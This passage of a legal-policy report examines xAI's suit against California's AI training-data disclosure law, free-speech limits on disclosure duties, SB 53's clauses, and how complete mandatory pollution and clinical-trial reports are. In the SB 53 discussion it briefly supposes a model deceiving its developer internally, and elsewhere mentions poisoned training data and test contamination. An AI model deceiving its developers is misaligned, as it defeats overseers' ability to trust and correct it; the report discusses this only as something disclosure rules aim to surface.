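On vagueness, Bernal pointed out that a precise list of twelve topics follows the words "high-level summary", and that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint. A list can be clear enough without being exhaustive. AB 2013 refers in one place to data used to "train" a system and in another to data used in its "development", which xAI says is a much larger set. Bernal left that real ambiguity for later. xAI also asked whether it would have to describe systems licensed from other developers, but it hadn't said that it licensed any.

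### The appeal

xAI appealed on March 17, 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from an advocacy group that supports the law. In its opening brief in May, the company called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California answered in July that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

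A Ninth Circuit panel heard xAI's challenge to California's AI disclosure law on November 18. The judges appeared skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The climate decision is presumably the one the court issued nine days earlier, which only partly favors California. Companies must report emissions from their own operations, but the court blocked requirements to report supply-chain emissions and climate-related financial risks (Mayer Brown, 2026, *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling*).

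The drug-price decision also bears on the takings claim. In January, xAI argued that its case was different because narrower laws call for a case-by-case judgment of whether the public needs the information, while AB 2013 makes developers publish everything in its categories. Even if the panel rejects that argument, xAI can return to the trial court with more specific evidence, because the appeal concerns only the refusal of an injunction.

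### How much do the twelve topics reveal?

The takings claim depends on how much detail AB 2013 requires. Five of the twelve topics cover only whether something is true, and a sixth, on data cleaning, also covers the purpose of the cleaning. In its motion, xAI concedes that answering several of these six would be harmless if "yes" or "no" were enough.

| Statutory topic | Least detailed answer the wording suggests | xAI's objection |
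|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | A general description of sources | Rivals would acquire the sources they lack |
| 2. How the data serve the system's purpose | A short description | Could reveal how xAI values each dataset |
| 3. Number of data points | A general range or estimate | Rivals could find gaps in their own data |
| 4. Types of data points | A short description | Could reveal xAI's mixture of text, images and audio |
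| 5. Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Yes or no | A secret if the state wants more than yes or no |
| 6. Purchase or licensing | Yes or no | Part of the secret about sources |
| 7. Personal information | Yes or no | A secret if the state wants more than yes or no |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | Yes or no | A secret if the state wants more than yes or no |
| 9. Cleaning or other processing | Yes or no, with the purpose | The methods are secret |
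| 10. Collection period | Dates, and whether collection continues | None specific |
| 11. Dates of first use | Dates | None specific |
| 12. Synthetic data | Yes or no | A secret if the state wants more than yes or no |

Sources are the hardest topic. A developer that trained a model on court records could write "publicly available information on the internet", which would fit almost any model. It could write "public legal records", which would tell a lawyer something useful without telling a rival where to look. Or it could name the less obvious websites it had used, such as Justia, a legal information site that xAI's motion cites as an example of a source that might give a developer an advantage. The phrase "sources or owners of the datasets" suggests that developers must give names, while "high-level summary" suggests that categories are enough.

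OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and didn't sue. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the two postings as high-level and general, especially OpenAI's. xAI describes its own posting as a "high-level, limited disclosure" that reveals no trade secrets, but its motion cites that posting under the title of its frontier AI framework, the document SB 53 requires.

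As of January 2026, the attorney general had neither issued guidance on AB 2013 nor begun to enforce it. The statute has no enforcement clause, so Sokhansanj expects the state to use its general unfair-competition law. In March, xAI complained to Bernal that California still hadn't properly told the court whether it planned to act, according to Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta*. Developers therefore don't know whether the state considers general answers sufficient.

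California's defense of AB 2013 may let companies use trade-secret claims to narrow their disclosure duty, even if they lose a challenge to the law. In February, the state told the court that the law doesn't require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). This position weakens the takings claim, but it also gives developers a reason to leave out anything they consider secret. If the state later rejected a developer's summary as too vague, the developer could cite the state's own statement in response.

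### Is the choice of data a real secret?

The developers have a good case that the choice of data is valuable. Competitors can use similar model designs and buy similar chips, so unusual data may explain why one model is better than another at a particular task. Much of this data is public, but finding out which sources improve a model can be expensive. A rival that learned the name of a useful archive could download or license it without repeating the experiments that showed its value. Even a combination of public sources can be a trade secret under California law if nobody else has put them together in that way.

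xAI adds that consumers would gain little in return. Most people judge a model by its answers, and published test results tell them more about those than a list of datasets does. The motion points to xAI's "model cards", which report such tests. There is also a less damaging alternative. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, though skeptical of the suit, acknowledges that disclosure to a regulator might serve part of the public interest.

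Hattingh mainly replies that a summary can leave out the valuable details. A developer with a new method of filtering data can say that it filters its data without explaining how. It can also say what kinds of data it uses without giving the proportions used at each stage of training. If xAI published no more than OpenAI and Anthropic did, he argues, information that general would very rarely qualify as a trade secret.

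He also thinks xAI underestimates how useful the summaries are. Collection dates can show where a model's knowledge may be out of date. Information about sources can help researchers judge whether someone could have planted harmful material in the training data, or whether it included the questions from a test the model scored well on. As a safety example, CAIDP says that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping with chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done so. But these benefits require more detail than "publicly available information on the internet", so California can't easily claim them while arguing that a very general summary is enough.

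### How the precedents apply to Grok

Bernal rejected the takings claim without deciding how much AB 2013 interfered with xAI's expectations. If the company identifies an actual trade secret, that question will come up again, and under *Monsanto* the answer may differ between models.

xAI began developing models in March and April 2023. A legislator introduced AB 2013 in January 2024, and the governor signed it that September. xAI's claim of surprise is strongest for the data behind Grok-1, which came out in November 2023, before the bill existed. Grok-2 followed in August 2024, while the bill was before the legislature. By the time xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025 and Grok-4 in July 2025, the governor had signed the law, and the company could have chosen its data with the coming duty in mind. Some of the data in the later models may be older, in which case the strength of the claim would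 not depend only on a model's release date.

xAI also objects that AB 2013 reaches back to models released since January 2022. That complaint would suit an older developer better, because xAI didn't start work until 2023.

California can argue, as Massachusetts did, that disclosure is a condition of doing business in the state. Hattingh considers this argument weaker for models already released, since a developer can no longer avoid the duty by staying out of the market. For new models, the condition is closer to the bargain Monsanto accepted after 1978. He also argues that xAI had no settled tradition to rely on. California already requires disclosure of the chemicals in products such as cleaning supplies and cookware, and no law had guaranteed protection for summaries of AI training data.

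The per se claim would avoid these questions about timing, because the state would owe compensation whatever xAI had expected. But Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won on that theory over a trade secret. The theory fits trade secrets awkwardly, since publishing a secret destroys it rather than transferring it to the government. If the theory succeeded, a legislature would have to pay for any trade secret it made public, even if it had given companies years of notice.

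SB 53 and the RAISE Act are less exposed to trade-secret claims because preventing catastrophes is a stronger public purpose than informing consumers. Both laws also allow trade-secret redactions, which Sokhansanj compares to a safety valve. A developer that wants to keep its data sources secret under AB 2013 has to persuade a judge, but under SB 53 it can redact the same kind of information from its framework without prior approval.

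## When can a company refuse disclosure on free-speech grounds?

The First Amendment limits laws that make companies speak as well as laws that silence them. If a disclosure duty violates it, a court can stop the state from enforcing the duty, whereas a company that wins under the Takings Clause may get only compensation.

Most disclosure duties survive a free-speech challenge. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier judge who listed requirements to file spill reports, accident reports and tax returns among thousands of routine rules that need no extensive free-speech analysis. Whether a disputed duty survives depends mainly on how strictly the court reviews it.

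### Three levels of review

The test most lenient toward the government comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe him no fees, but he didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. It reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because customers benefit from the information, so an advertiser has little constitutionally protected interest in leaving facts out. Under this test, a required statement must be purely factual and uncontroversial, and the rule must be reasonably related to the state's purpose without being unduly burdensome.

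*Zauderer* is an exception to the usual test for commercial speech, as Inside Class Actions' *Citing First Amendment Issues, Ninth Circuit Kills Prop 65 Glyphosate Warning Requirement* (2023) explains. The judge in xAI's case applied the usual test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

Courts generally apply strict scrutiny when a law requires statements that are not commercial speech. The state must then show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and it usually loses.

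Suppose the state makes the chemical plant with the leaking valve post a notice at its gate. If the notice must give the number of liters spilled, a court would probably apply *Zauderer*. If it must warn that the solvent causes cancer, and scientists disagree about whether it does, the court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny. If it must give the plant's opinion on whether the chemical industry has treated the town fairly, the court would apply strict scrutiny.

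*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates (NIFLA) v. Becerra* (2018) made *Zauderer* harder for governments to use. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was accurate, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own and because abortion is not an "uncontroversial" topic. The Court also held that a state relying on *Zauderer* must show a harm that is more than hypothetical, but said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

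Judges disagree about how broadly this ruling applies. California listed the weedkiller glyphosate as a chemical requiring a cancer warning after an international agency called it "probably carcinogenic", a conclusion that other regulators rejected. In the Ninth Circuit's *NAWG, et al v. Rob Bonta, et al* (2023), the majority held that the warning was too controversial to be reviewed under *Zauderer* and that it failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because California could have spread the message itself. Judge Mary Schroeder dissented, objecting that the majority had relied on an abortion case to decide a question of consumer protection.

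### The conflict-minerals phrase

In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make companies report on minerals that might finance armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The SEC's rule covered listed companies whose products needed tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. A company first had to check whether its minerals came from the DRC or a neighboring country. If they might have, it had to trace them more thoroughly and publish a report identifying any products that had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

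The National Association of Manufacturers challenged a U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission rule on minerals that might have financed armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). The rule required companies to trace these minerals, report on their origin, and state when products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In April 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the tracing and reporting requirements but struck down the required phrase on free-speech grounds. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that the phrase made a company tell consumers that its products were "ethically tainted". Under the ruling, a phone maker could be required to name the country its tin came from, but not to describe its phones in words that implied blame for a war.

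The judges reheard the case after the full court decided, in a dispute over meat labels, that *Zauderer* applies to disclosure requirements with purposes other than preventing deception. In August 2015 they reached the same result by two votes to one, this time mainly because the majority thought *Zauderer* covered only advertising and product labels. Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, finding it "strange" that a statement about a product should face a harder test in a single yearly report than in advertising or on a label.

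In April 2014, SEC staff explained that companies still had to file their reports and, for the affected products, name the processing facilities, give the countries of origin if known, and describe their efforts to find the mine. They didn't have to label any product as conflict free, not found to be conflict free, or undeterminable. They needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. The D.C. Circuit had not ruled against the audit requirement, so the guidance removed an outside check on companies' tracing.

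In April 2017, after the case had ended, the SEC's staff cut the duty further by saying they would not recommend enforcement against companies that reported only on their initial inquiry. Companies could therefore skip the thorough tracing with little risk, even though the manufacturers had won a ruling against only one phrase and the courts had upheld the tracing requirement.

### X Corp. and hate speech

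A 2022 California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to publish their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. Each report had to state whether and how the company defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how it dealt with such posts. X Corp. (formerly Twitter) sued.

The Ninth Circuit ruled for X in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024. It held that the reports on these categories were not commercial speech, because they required a company to describe its practices in the state's terms and so implied opinions on what it should moderate. For example, one company may treat a post opposing immigration as racist while another treats it as ordinary politics, so a report that defines racism shows which view the company takes. The court applied strict scrutiny and ordered an injunction against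 these parts of the law.

In a February 2025 settlement, California accepted a permanent ban on enforcing the provisions about the disputed categories and agreed to pay about $345,000 toward X's legal costs. Social media companies must still publish their terms of service and report to the state on matters such as enforcement. This is another negotiated partial disclosure, in which the state receives each company's rules but can't require figures that would let it compare how companies treat hate speech.

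### NetChoice and required risk assessments

*NetChoice v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2024, is the case most relevant to AI safety frameworks because it concerned reports about risk. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses, before launching a service that children were likely to use, to assess whether its data practices might cause children "material detriment". NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the law.

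The Ninth Circuit held that the assessments compelled businesses to "opine on potential harm to children". Businesses also had to plan how to reduce the risks they found, and the court concluded that this made them "censors for the State", because they would have to judge which content was harmful and then limit it. California argued that the First Amendment didn't apply to confidential reports to a regulator. The court rejected this argument, applied strict scrutiny and upheld the injunction against the assessments.

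A second ruling in March 2026, on the rest of the law, helped both sides. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling On California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act*, the court lifted an injunction against the whole statute but found terms such as "materially detrimental" and "well-being" too vague to enforce. The terms were unclear in borderline cases, and *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (Johnson, 2026) lists the court's examples: sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. The court also repeated that a group seeking to overturn an entire law must show more than a few unconstitutional applications. A single developer can avoid that burden by challenging the law only as it applies to itself.

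### Why California's two climate laws fared differently

California passed two climate-reporting laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own sources (Scope 1), from the energy they buy (Scope 2), and from suppliers, customers and others they don't control (Scope 3). SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) gives the court's estimates that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

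The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued to block California's two climate disclosure laws. They argued that the laws made companies speak about climate change "even if they have said nothing about climate, emissions, or sustainability", as quoted in Legal Newsline's *Biz groups, states ask SCOTUS to block California emissions reporting laws*. A trial judge refused to block either law in August 2025. That November, the Ninth Circuit suspended one of them, SB 261, during the appeal and gave no reasons, according to WilmerHale's *California's Climate Disclosure Laws* (2025).

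On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit allowed Scope 1 and 2 reporting to proceed but found Scope 3 reporting and SB 261 likely unconstitutional. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the majority treated the Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny without deciding whether the more lenient *Zauderer* test was available.

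The requirement to disclose Scope 3 emissions failed on free-speech grounds because the figures concern other companies' conduct. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that companies would have had to collect the data from suppliers or use estimates such as industry averages, and that the court doubted either would be accurate enough.

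SB 261 failed for a different reason. To comply, a company would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its strategy. The court considered these subjective judgments on a politically contested subject.

Evidence also mattered. California could cite studies showing that emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting, but it had no comparable evidence for Scope 3. The court also rejected the state's claim that SB 253 would prevent misleading advertising, because the state hadn't shown that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people.

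The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court must now decide whether SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 duties. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 duties may fall too. That outcome is less likely because SB 253 includes a clause meant to preserve its valid parts if a court strikes down others, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. Petitions for rehearing were due by November 23. Judge Mark Bennett, who dissented in part, would have blocked all of SB 253. In his view, emissions figures don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful.

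### Does filing with a regulator change the answer?

Letting companies file confidentially protects a state from most takings claims, but it helps much less against free-speech claims. The assessment requirement in *NetChoice* failed even though the assessments were confidential.

The Ninth Circuit discussed reports to regulators at length in *Stolfi*, the 2025 drug-price case. Oregon required drug makers to report large price increases and explain the factors behind them. The state normally publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires publishing them. By May 2020 drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports, and Oregon has never published any information they claimed as secret.

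The drug makers argued that every required report is compelled speech and must face strict scrutiny unless it counts as commercial speech. Oregon replied that a report to a regulator should face strict scrutiny only if it requires a political or ideological statement. Judge Lucy Koh found Oregon's approach more convincing because the tests for commercial speech developed around advertisements, and a report to a regulator doesn't advertise anything. She also relied on a 1988 Supreme Court ruling that North Carolina couldn't make professional fundraisers tell donors how much of the money they kept. The Court suggested that the state could instead collect the figures and publish them itself, which would interfere less with the fundraisers' speech to donors.

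However, Koh left the choice between the two approaches open because Oregon's law survived under both. The partoftheappeal commentary *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* therefore goes too far when it treats Oregon's approach as the rule in the Ninth Circuit. The climate ruling seems closer to the drug makers' approach. Scope 3 figures are estimates of quantities, not political statements, but the court applied strict scrutiny because it didn't consider them commercial speech.

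The drug makers asked the Supreme Court in February 2026 to review *Stolfi*. xAI filed a brief supporting them, according to the Court's docket in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day* (2026). The case concerns drug prices, but it may decide how courts review every report to a regulator, which would give an AI company an interest in the outcome. Oregon answered that the Ninth Circuit had applied settled law.

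### SB 53, clause by clause

Some duties under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, require facts, some require judgments about risk, and several require both.

| SB 53 duty | Main content | Who reads it | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Facts, such as release date and intended uses | Public | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, allowed |
| Frontier AI framework | The developer's practices, including how it sets danger thresholds | Public | Terms of service, still required, and content categories, blocked |
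| Risk summary for a released model | Test results and judgments about catastrophic risk | Public | SB 261, blocked |
| Role of outside evaluators | Facts | Public | Scope 1 and 2 emissions, allowed |
| Critical safety incident report | Facts, plus the reasons the event qualifies | State, confidentially | Accident and spill reports, routine |
| Internal-use risk summary | Judgments about catastrophic risk | State, confidentially | *NetChoice* assessments, blocked |

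The basic transparency report is the easiest to defend because it describes a product that the developer offers to customers and includes facts, such as the release date, that nobody seriously disputes.

The framework is harder to classify. Much of it describes what the company does, such as who reviews a model before release. But the developer must also explain how it decides that a capability could pose a catastrophic risk, using the state's definition of that risk. A developer that considers such risks unrealistic could argue, as X did about hate speech, that the law forces it to describe its work in the state's terms. California could reply that companies disagree about which posts are racist, but not about whether 50 deaths from a nerve agent would be a catastrophe. SB 53's numerical definition also avoids part of the vagueness problem in *NetChoice*, although words such as "materially"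 remain open to argument.

A free-speech claim fits poorly against the separate duty to follow the published framework, because that duty governs what the company does after publication.

The risk summary for a released model combines measurement and prediction. It is a fact that a model answered 70% of a set of virology questions correctly, but a developer who concludes from this that the model could not help an amateur make a weapon is predicting how people will use it. A court that follows the climate ruling might treat that prediction as the ruling treated SB 261. But SB 261 required companies to discuss politics and their business strategy, while SB 53 requires developers to discuss the effects of their product. In *NetChoice*, the court objected to assessments that went beyond a company's products to "highly controversial issues of public concern", which suggests that judgments about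 a product's safety are less suspect.

A developer could also point out that some of this harm comes from the text a model writes, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. A duty to assess that risk may therefore push the company to restrict what its model writes, which resembles the censorship concern in *NetChoice*. SB 53 reduces the problem by excluding information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are also much easier to restrict lawfully than content that might upset a teenager.

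The internal-use summary is the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. It covers models the company has not offered to anyone, so it doesn't help customers decide what to buy. Because it is confidential, investors can't use it either, whereas the Scope 1 and 2 figures counted as commercial speech partly because investors could use them. Confidentiality may therefore make it harder for California to persuade a court to apply intermediate scrutiny, even though it makes the duty less burdensome. Under Oregon's approach in *Stolfi*, this wouldn't matter unless a judge considered catastrophic AI risk an ideological subject.

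Companies could make the same argument against incident reporting, since no sale is involved when a model deceives its developer inside the company. But if the argument succeeded, it would also threaten duties to report chemical spills and train accidents. Most judges would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

### Could SB 53 survive strict scrutiny?

California would have a better case for SB 53 than it had for SB 261. Preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. The court thought the state could pursue its climate aims by encouraging voluntary disclosure and could estimate Scope 3 emissions itself. But voluntary disclosure is least reliable when companies have bad news to report, and officials can't estimate the dangers of an unreleased AI model that they can't examine.

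California's defense is weakest on evidence. The state could show that emissions fell after companies began to report them, but it can't easily show that publishing a framework prevents a catastrophe that has never happened. If the state relied on *Zauderer* instead, a developer could cite *NIFLA* to argue that the harm is hypothetical.

The court also said California could regulate emissions directly instead of requiring SB 261's reports. For AI, direct regulation would look more like the vetoed SB 1047, which companies opposed much more strongly than SB 53. If a developer defeated SB 53 on free-speech grounds, legislators would have a reason to try direct regulation again.

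### What scholars disagree about

Scholars differ over whose interests the First Amendment protects when a company speaks commercially. Robert Post, in *Compelled Commercial Speech* (2015), argues that it mainly protects the public's access to information, so a rule that adds accurate facts usually serves the Amendment's purpose. Eric Goldman, in *The Constitutionality of Mandating Editorial Transparency* (2022), emphasizes the effect on the speaker. He argues that a company will change its decisions about what to publish and remove to avoid trouble with officials if they can demand explanations.

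The same disagreement arises in xAI's challenge to the training-data law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, joined by 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the law to ingredient and country-of-origin labels, according to 01net's *Legal Nonprofit LASST and Broad Coalition Defend the Public's Right to Know*. The group and California both argue for a test close to *Zauderer*. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* says such a test would also protect other disclosure laws.

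The comparison with labels is persuasive for facts about a model. It is less persuasive for risk summaries, because a food maker has to list its ingredients but doesn't have to estimate how likely they are to cause death. Goldman's objection is strongest where a report concerns lawful opinions and weakest where it concerns a stolen model or a cyberattack.

If a court accepted the free-speech objection only for judgments about risk, developers might still have to publish their test results but could leave out their conclusions. Conflict-minerals reports worked similarly after 2014, when companies had to name smelters and countries but not say whether a product was conflict free. Readers can look up a smelter, but few could tell from a virology score whether a model is dangerous, so the developer's conclusion is often the part they need most.

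## How complete and accurate are mandatory reports?

A company can fail a disclosure duty by sending no report, a late one, or one that is wrong or nearly empty. Outsiders can count missing and late reports if they know which reports were due. But they usually have to measure what the company reported themselves to find out whether a report is accurate, so there is much less evidence about accuracy.

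### Do reported emissions match the air?

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is a public EPA database of pollution from individual plants. Each year, the plants it covers report how many pounds of each listed chemical they released into air, water and land. They estimate many of these figures instead of measuring them, and the EPA audits only a few reports a year. Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, which some researchers took as evidence that disclosure itself reduces pollution, but actual releases may have fallen by a different amount.

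De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from EPA pollution monitors. The monitors didn't always show reductions as large as those the plants reported. The comparison is imprecise because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other sources that don't report their emissions.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of data, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. If the monitor readings for a chemical roughly follow this pattern, the plants' reports should too. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, and they concluded that plants were not reporting accurate estimates of these two chemicals. The test can't distinguish lying from guesswork, because rounding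 every estimate to 500 pounds would also distort the digits.

Later research gives more support to the lead figures. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same digit test and found an improvement in accuracy that puzzled them. *The Hidden Toll of Airborne Lead* (2025) uses reported leaks of lead, combined with wind speed, to predict how much lead is in the air near a plant. That method would fail if the reports were entirely invented, but it could still work if they were too low, as long as they rose and fell with the true emissions.

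Some errors make a company look worse than it is. EPA left four plants out of a chart of lead emissions because their parent company had mistakenly overstated their emissions by tens of thousands of pounds. The company later corrected the reports.

### Plants that drop below the threshold

A plant can also drop out of the inventory legally. It generally has to report a chemical only if it manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of it a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. These thresholds apply to the amount the plant handles, not the amount it releases. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,900. Its actual releases have fallen by 5%, but the releases recorded in the inventory will fall by 100%.

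Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated the size of this effect in Massachusetts, which also makes plants report how much of each chemical they use. According to an earlier version of her study, in EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004), 1,092 plants filed 23,200 reports on individual chemicals between 1990 and 1999. In 3,758 cases, a plant stopped reporting a chemical from one year to the next. The state asked why on its form, and plants answered in about a third of these cases. In two-thirds of the answers, the plant said it still used the chemical but in an amount below the threshold.

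Bennear used these answers to predict the reasons of the plants that hadn't replied. She then calculated the fall in total releases under three assumptions about plants that had dropped below the threshold.

| Assumed releases after a plant drops below the threshold | Fall in total releases, 1991–1999 |
|---|---|
| None, as users of the data implicitly assume | 53.9% |
| Falling at the average rate of plants still reporting | 36.4% |
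| Unchanged from the last report | 30.9% |

If plants that stopped reporting kept releasing the same amounts, their missing reports account for 23 of the 54 percentage points of apparent improvement, or about 40%. This assumption is meant as an upper limit, but it is less extreme than it looks because in the 287 cases where a plant later resumed reporting a chemical, its releases were on average 796 pounds higher than in its last report before the gap.

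The estimate depends heavily on the predicted reasons. When Bennear counted only plants that had said they were below the threshold, the share fell to about 15%. That figure is probably too low, because it treats every plant that didn't answer as having stopped its releases. Pollution in Massachusetts fell under either estimate.

Missing reports distorted comparisons between plants more. Bennear sorted plants into four groups by their releases and found that missing reports could put a plant in the wrong group up to 45% of the time. A regulator using the inventory to choose which plants to inspect could easily overlook a polluter that no longer appeared in it.

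Lower thresholds make it harder for plants to drop out of reporting. The EPA cut the threshold to 10 pounds for mercury in 2000 and to 100 pounds for lead in 2001, according to slides by Bennear. A plant that uses tons of lead can't get below 100 pounds by trimming its purchases.

### Is moving rock a release?

Metal mines began reporting to the inventory for 1998 and immediately became its largest source by weight. To reach the ore, a mine digs up huge amounts of rock that naturally contains small amounts of metal, then piles the waste rock on its own land. The EPA counted the metal in the pile as a release to land. Mining companies objected that they had only moved the metal and that the figures made them look like the country's worst polluters. But rain can wash metals out of broken rock much faster than out of rock underground, so moving the rock can create a danger.

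The companies won an important part of this dispute in *Barrick Goldstrike Mines v. Whitman* (2003), when a federal judge ruled that mines could apply an existing exemption for low concentrations to their waste rock. The exemption applies below 1% for most chemicals and below 0.1% for those that can cause cancer. A million tons of waste rock containing 0.5% copper compounds holds 5,000 tons of them, which a mine no longer had to count. Its reported releases could fall sharply without any change at the site.

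Metal mining still affects the national trend enough to hide changes in other industries. EPA (2019) reported that total releases fell by 7% between 2007 and 2017, or by 37% without metal mining. EPA (2021) reported that by 2019 the total fall since 2007 had grown to 19%, but was still 37% without metal mining. Almost all of the apparent progress in those two years therefore came from mines. The inventory adds up pounds of chemicals that differ greatly in toxicity and in how many people they reach, so these percentages don't measure changes in danger.

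### Missing and late clinical trials

A public registry makes missing clinical trial reports much easier to count. A 2007 US law requires sponsors of certain drug and medical device trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the trial's main outcome. Most registered studies, including the earliest safety trials of new drugs, fall outside the law, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

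For ten years, it was unclear exactly which trials the law covered. A 2012 study found that 22% of trials had reported, and a 2015 study found that 13% had reported on time, but both wrongly included exempt trials. A rule that took effect in January 2017 settled the question and based the definition on information that sponsors enter in the registry.

For *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre downloaded the whole registry and found 4,209 trials that were identifiably due to report results by September 16, 2019. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of them on time (40.9%) and another 964 late (22.9%). The remaining 1,523 (36.2%) had no results. The median time to report was 424 days, 59 days more than the law allows.

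After adjusting for other differences between trials, DeVito and his colleagues found that companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities, hospitals and other nongovernmental sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time. Sponsors with many registered trials also did far better than those with few, which suggests that much of the failure came from poor organization. But once a company's trial was overdue, it was more likely to stay unreported than other sponsors' overdue trials. Some companies may have been hiding bad results, though the study didn't compare good results with bad ones.

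The study has two main weaknesses. It relies on dates and descriptions that sponsors entered themselves, although the law makes them responsible for errors. It also left out trials whose status depended on confidential information, so the true number of overdue trials was probably higher. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a court ruling in February 2020 added to the backlog by extending the duty to older trials.

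In 2026 the FDA did its own count and found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law probably covers. On March 30 it wrote to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials, according to TechTarget's *FDA reminds sponsors, researchers to report clinical trial results*. The 29.6% share is lower than the 36.2% of 2019, but it may not show an improvement. King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that the agency didn't disclose which years it had examined. If it included many older trials, the share could be lower because their sponsors had more time to report.

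### Fines that nobody pays

The FDA can fine a sponsor up to $10,000 a day, adjusted for inflation. DeVito and his colleagues estimated that it could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019, but they found no record of any fines. By spring 2026 the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices, but still had not fined anyone (McDermott, *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*). It also rejected a petition to impose fines from Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a student-founded group, but agreed to publish its preliminary warnings (Citeline, *Clinical Trial Reporting*). In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

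The few formal notices FDA has sent seem to work. Acceleron Pharma received the first in 2021, over a canceled cancer drug, and then posted its results. Ocugen received one in 2022, over an eye drug that had failed in a late-stage trial, and posted its results within the 30-day deadline. But when FDA decides on a fine, it considers any correction the sponsor made after the notice, according to its *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement page. A sponsor therefore loses little by waiting for a notice, and most sponsors never receive one.

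Compliance is much better when a company needs the FDA's approval for a drug. Zou, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval*, examined trials behind approvals of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors had posted results for 10 of 101 trials that predated the 2007 law and for all 41 that it covered, 32 of them within 30 days of the drug's approval. The sample is small and leaves out drugs that never reached the market, whose results companies have more reason to withhold. Still, the contrast fits Oliver's prediction that organizations resist less when they depend on whoever imposes the rule. Sponsors also complete and publish most of the studies that the FDA requires when it approves a drug, according to RAPS's *Study* (2026).

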